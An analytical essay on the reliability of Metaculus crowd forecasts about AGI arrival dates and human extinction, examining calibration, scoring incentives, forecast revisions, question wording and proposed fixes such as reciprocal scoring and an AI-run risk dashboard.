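Prieto's analysis again provides the closest evidence on the Metaculus crowd itself. The crowd underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the crowd may no longer make the same errors. The underestimated benchmark progress suggests that the AGI dates are too late, while Dillon's finding that events happen less often than the crowd expects suggests that they are too early. It isn't obvious which correction a reader should apply.

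Accuracy on settled questions offers even less support for forecasts of extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so short-run results could not settle the disagreement.

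Very small probabilities are also hard to check over any time horizon. If a crowd gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent events, about one should happen. But if the true chance were 3%, one or none would still happen about a fifth of the time. Reliably distinguishing 1% from 3% would take several hundred such forecasts, and that would only show that the crowd is calibrated at 1% on events that can happen more than once.

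### How the AGI dates have moved

The AGI questions have not resolved, but Metaculus forecasters have been revising their answers for more than six years. The table shows the median forecasts reported by The Decoder, Hadshar and Metaculus's own pages.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open |
| 2022, about a year before the 2023 figures | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
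| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

January 2026, the median date in the 2023 weak AGI forecast, passed without the question resolving. This alone doesn't show that the forecast was poorly calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster should see half of all median dates pass before the event happens. Whether some system had already met the criteria is a separate dispute.

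The forecast date has since moved to 2027, which is not a fault either. Suppose the median is three years away and, as long as AGI has not arrived, its chance of arriving is the same every year. After a year without AGI, the median is still three years away, so the forecast date is a year later.

Big revisions aren't errors in themselves either, but we can test whether forecasts move too much. If someone updates correctly on a yes-or-no question, the squared changes in their probability *p* should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). When a forecast goes straight from 50% to 100%, the squared change and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25. When it goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and then to 100%, the squared changes add up to 0.57 for the same fall. One such case may be bad luck, but a forecaster whose squared changes habitually exceed the fall in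 uncertainty is overreacting.

Grilo applied this test to the second half of each question's life. Average movement exceeded the average fall in uncertainty, at 0.024 compared with 0.019 overall and 0.022 compared with 0.014 for AI questions. This is consistent with overreaction, but he couldn't rule out chance.

The general AI median recently made this kind of round trip, from April 2030 to June 2033 and back in under two years. Alternating good and bad news about AI could justify these moves. Changes in who was forecasting may also have contributed, as the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 over the period. One question's path isn't enough evidence to tell whether the moves were justified.

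Nearly all the revisions before 2023 moved towards earlier dates, which raises a different doubt. A well-calibrated crowd shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its next revision, so a long run of moves in one direction suggests that it was reacting too slowly to new evidence. But these moves may have had only a few causes, mainly the surprising abilities of successive language models, so they shouldn't be counted as many independent errors.

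If a system meets the general AI criteria in 2030, the crowd's 2022 median of mid-2057 will have been 27 years too late for an event about eight years away. Even an error that large wouldn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated, since by October 2022 it gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030. At least recently, the crowd's ranges have held up better than its medians. In February 2025, the middle half of its distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and every later median in the table falls within that range.

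## Whether scoring and wording reward accurate answers about AGI and extinction

Metaculus's scoring rule is proper, so users who want the best score should report what they believe. But this only works if the site can score the forecast whichever way the question turns out, which it can't do for questions about extinction.

### Why points favour a low extinction forecast

Suppose a user believes the chance of extinction is *q* and enters *p*. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

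(1 − *q*)*p*² + *q*(1 − *p*)²

The first term covers survival and the second covers extinction. The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero when *p* = *q*, so an honest answer gives the lowest expected penalty. But nobody is left to receive a score after an extinction, so only the first term, (1 − *q*)*p*², matters to the user. That term is lowest at *p* = 0 whatever the user believes.

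The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses has the same flaw. If humanity survives, a user who believes the risk of extinction is 10% and enters 10% scores ln 0.9, or −0.105, but would score −0.001 by entering the minimum of 0.1%. The score of −6.9 for entering 0.1% if humanity dies out should deter this, but no one would be left to receive it. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores partly because one of its goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences, but the penalty can't work for extinction.

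In the discussion of the extinction question, a Metaculus user half-jokingly advised forecasting the lowest possible probability, because forecasters will collect the points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the result if it doesn't. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the remark and suspected that some forecasters took such advice seriously, or were careless about long-range questions for other reasons. The commenter warned readers against deferring to Metaculus on those questions.

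Another user replied that the strategy gains almost nothing, because the points matter only if the person who earned them is alive in 2100, Metaculus still exists and that person still cares. One participant guessed at probabilities of 1%, 6% and 15% for these conditions, or about one in 10,000 for all three, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. This is a good answer to the charge that users game the question, but it also means that the points give nobody a reason to think hard about extinction. Accuracy has to come from other motives, such as reputation or wanting to know the truth.

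Some users clearly have such motives. The community prediction of 1% is ten times the lowest permitted entry, so the typical user isn't simply maximising points. The page for jzima's extinction question also links to one about when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe wipes out humanity before 2300. By October 2025, 71 people had answered that question, even though nobody can ever earn points from it, because either the catastrophe doesn't happen or nobody survives to award them.

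Still, a minority of users could pull the median down. If three in ten entered 0.1% to earn points and everyone else honestly gave something higher, the crowd's median would be only the 29th percentile of the honest forecasts. A median of 1% means that not everyone did this, but it could still be moderately biased downward.

### Rewards that arrive late

At a 5% yearly discount, a reward due in 2080 is worth today about 7.5% of its full value. A reward due in January 2100, when the extinction question closes, is worth less than 3%, while one due in late 2030, around the median forecast date for general AI, is worth more than 80%. The delay in rewards is therefore a much weaker objection to the AGI forecasts than to the extinction forecast.

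Delay can also push forecasts toward the answer that could resolve sooner. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a leading forecaster on another site, CSET-Foretell, about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster said they would earn many points if the answer was Yes, but that a No might take five years to resolve, and by then they probably wouldn't care about the score.

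On an AGI question, the same reasoning favours early dates. Suppose a user thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050. At a 5% discount a year, a point earned in 2030 is worth 0.82 of a point today, and one earned in 2050 is worth 0.31. The user gets the best discounted score by splitting the probability in that ratio, entering 73% for 2030 instead of 50%. Few users are likely to work this out, but anyone who mainly cares about being proved right soon has a similar incentive.

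Metaculus's current rules do little to make the reward arrive sooner. Each question has a "spot scoring time", which was 13 November 2017 for extinction, the day after the question opened, and 20 January 2020 for weak AGI, two days after it opened. Metaculus's spot score counts only the forecast standing at that time, but the site still needs the outcome to calculate it. If humanity survives, Metaculus will calculate spot scores for the extinction question in 2100, using the forecasts that people had made by the question's second day.

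The ordinary Baseline and Peer scores cover later forecasts, but they give users little reward for keeping an AGI forecast up to date, because any time left after an early resolution counts as zero. The weak AGI question is scheduled to run for 180 years. If it resolves in September 2027, a user who forecast from the first day will have fewer than eight years of scores averaged over 180 years, and will receive about 4% of the score that the same accuracy would bring on a question that ran its full course. Metaculus also awards medals for accuracy, including medals that cover longer periods for longer-term questions, but users can't win one until the outcomes are known.

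### Copying and prizes

Users can do well on Metaculus without knowing much about a question. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer who just copied the community median could reach the top 100 within months under the points system at the time. The newer Peer score doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and a fourth copies their median of 60%. If the event happens, the copier's logarithmic score is −0.51, while the other three average −0.78. If it doesn't happen, the copier's score equals their average of −0.92.

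Copying the median leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't directly make the forecast worse. But *Mantic Monday*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that copying makes the crowd's agreement look stronger than it is. The 1,900 forecasters on the general AI question may therefore represent far fewer independent judgements. Sempere and Lawsen add that people who copy tend not to update, which slows the crowd's response to news.

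Prizes also give forecasters who want to finish among the top few a reason to stand out, even if that makes their forecasts less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen used Metaculus's scoring rule to simulate a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and 30 other players. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers, and 17.3% of the time after changing the spread of the forecast on two questions. Distorting one forecast helped much less when the tournament had about ten or more questions. A Metaculus representative said on a forum that the site planned to put more than 20 questions in most contests for this reason.

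Prizes can also discourage people from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, because it was better not to share. These incentives matter more for the track record than for the AGI and extinction forecasts, which people make on standing questions rather than in short contests for money.

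### Extinction forecasts that are hard to reconcile

Commenters have contrasted the extinction question with the higher risk implied by the "Ragnarök" series, a set of Metaculus questions about population collapse by 2100. In September 2023, skill-weighted forecasts on that series gave a 3.4% chance of near-extinction from AI and about 3.7% from all the listed causes together. But the series defines near-extinction as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. If the population started at eight billion, 400 million people could still be alive, whereas the extinction question requires that nobody is. Near-extinction should therefore be more likely than extinction, so the figures don't contradict each other.

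The forecasts are fairly consistent with each other. On a separate question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that humans would die out within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, if it fell that far by 2100. Multiplying that by the 3.7% chance of such a fall gives 0.8%, close to the 1% on the extinction question. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the forecasts come from different people and different years.

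The forecasts of smaller catastrophes are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 figures, the chances of losing a tenth of the population to each listed cause, including a category for other risks, add up to about 13%. If the list is complete, the chance of such a loss from any cause can't exceed that sum. Yet the community prediction for any cause was 33% in October 2025. Forecasters may have become more worried since 2023, but part of the gap probably comes from how the forecasts were combined, because the skill-weighted forecast on the any-cause question had been lower than the community prediction in the past.

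The choice between median and mean can matter even more. In January 2025, Metaculus's question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If both figures weight all forecasters equally, half of them gave 1% or less and the other half must have averaged at least 37%.

Neither average is clearly right. Eight users entering 99% and 36 entering 1% would produce almost the same two figures, and the eight might be serious pessimists or people who didn't take the question seriously. Their forecasts wouldn't change the median in either case. Metaculus could check which average had done better on a question that resolved often, but not on this one.

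### Whether the AGI questions are about AGI

Metaculus will probably be able to score its AGI questions one day, so the wording of the questions is a bigger concern than the forecasters' incentives. The crowd is forecasting when a system will pass a list of tests, but people quote the date as a forecast of AGI.

The two dates could differ in either direction. As Todd objected, a system could pass the tests without being able to manage long projects. A very capable chatbot could also fail a Turing test by refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon, since the refusal would reveal that it was an AI. The question resolves only once someone has built a system that passes, and a company with a powerful model may have no reason to remove those refusals.

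Forecasters may also answer with their own idea of AGI in mind rather than the written criteria. Other forecasts on Metaculus suggest some confusion about the terms. The crowd's median for weak AGI is September 2027, and a smaller group expects the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI, which would be January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" AI. That order would look strange to someone who saw only the headlines, although medians don't add up exactly, the groups differ, and a superintelligence might lack the robotic skills that the general AI question requires.

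By 2026 people were publicly arguing about whether AI had nearly met the weak AGI criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, counted three of the four as met in a February post. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick added in March that forecasters nevertheless expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

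Mollick's list shows that AI can do these tasks, but it doesn't satisfy the question, because it names three different models and the question requires one system to do everything. A newer model could presumably match all three, but the SAT criterion requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Large models are trained on so much text that it probably includes more than that, and developers seldom publish exactly what they used. This may explain how the forecast date could move later while AI improved, since once the abilities exist, the date depends on whether someone builds a system that meets the conditions and demonstrates it.

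In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the remaining game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, with pauses to reason. If the 100 hours allowed by the criterion are measured in game time, the pauses don't use up any of them, but if the system has to play at human speed, stopping to think is a serious advantage. Astra's training data may also have included guides to the game, while the criterion requires a system that learns it from the screen alone. By early December there was no report that Metaculus had resolved the question. If the dispute goes to the question's author and two experts, the answer will depend partly on how those three people read the rules, and forecasters have to predict that as well as AI progress.

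Resolving a Metaculus question about AGI wouldn't end the wider argument about AGI. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* faults Huang for never saying what he meant by AGI, and Marcus for turning to a list of ten requirements from a bet when he had helped to develop a definition. Forrester thinks several of those requirements are closer to superintelligence. Metaculus's criteria are at least fixed and public, so people can argue about whether a system meets them. But a date for meeting them doesn't show when AI will satisfy Huang, Marcus or an employer.

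### Proposed repairs

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the forecasts of another skilled group, so organisers can score them as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting for the outcome. If the groups can't communicate, the evidence available to both should be the best guide to the other group's forecasts, which gives forecasters a reason to study it carefully.

However, the method rewards agreement even when both groups are wrong. If each gives a 1% chance of extinction and the true risk is 5%, both receive perfect scores. The method also discourages people from reporting unusual views. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 1% gets the best score by predicting 1%.

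Prediction markets can reward traders early in a different way, because they can sell their shares before the event. *Mantic Monday* describes a bet on whether the world will warm by at least two degrees over a century. Someone who buys a Yes share for 50 cents might sell it for 80 cents after ten years of rapid warming. Metaculus could imitate this by scoring today's forecasts against the crowd's forecast a few years from now. But this works only if evidence arrives gradually, and extinction could come with little warning.

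Real money wouldn't necessarily make people more careful about such distant events. In another of the post's examples, a market invests traders' stakes in an index fund that grows by 5% a year. After a century, the fund alone would return 131 times the original stake. A trader who also corrected a 5% error in the market's price would get 138 times, and few people would do much research for that difference.

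Another way to get earlier feedback is to forecast smaller disasters too, as in the project Harford described. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes over periods from six months to the end of the century. At its launch in September, the dashboard's median forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

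AIRO also tracks smaller losses from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. An incident can reach a threshold through deaths or equivalent illness or economic damage, with $220 billion in damage counting the same as 100,000 deaths. But if such events remain rare, the dashboard could get little feedback for years.

The dashboard also links risk to a measure of AI progress that people can check much sooner. The models forecast a top score of 176 in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Each model's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 when it was conditioned on a score at the 75th percentile of that model's forecast. People will be able to check the score forecast in March 2027, but the result won't show whether a higher score makes a catastrophe about 1.4 times as likely.

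These sources still disagree about the risk. AIRO gave a 19% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of human experts gave 10% on a similar question. Metaculus's forecast is 33%, and although its question is worded slightly differently, the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.
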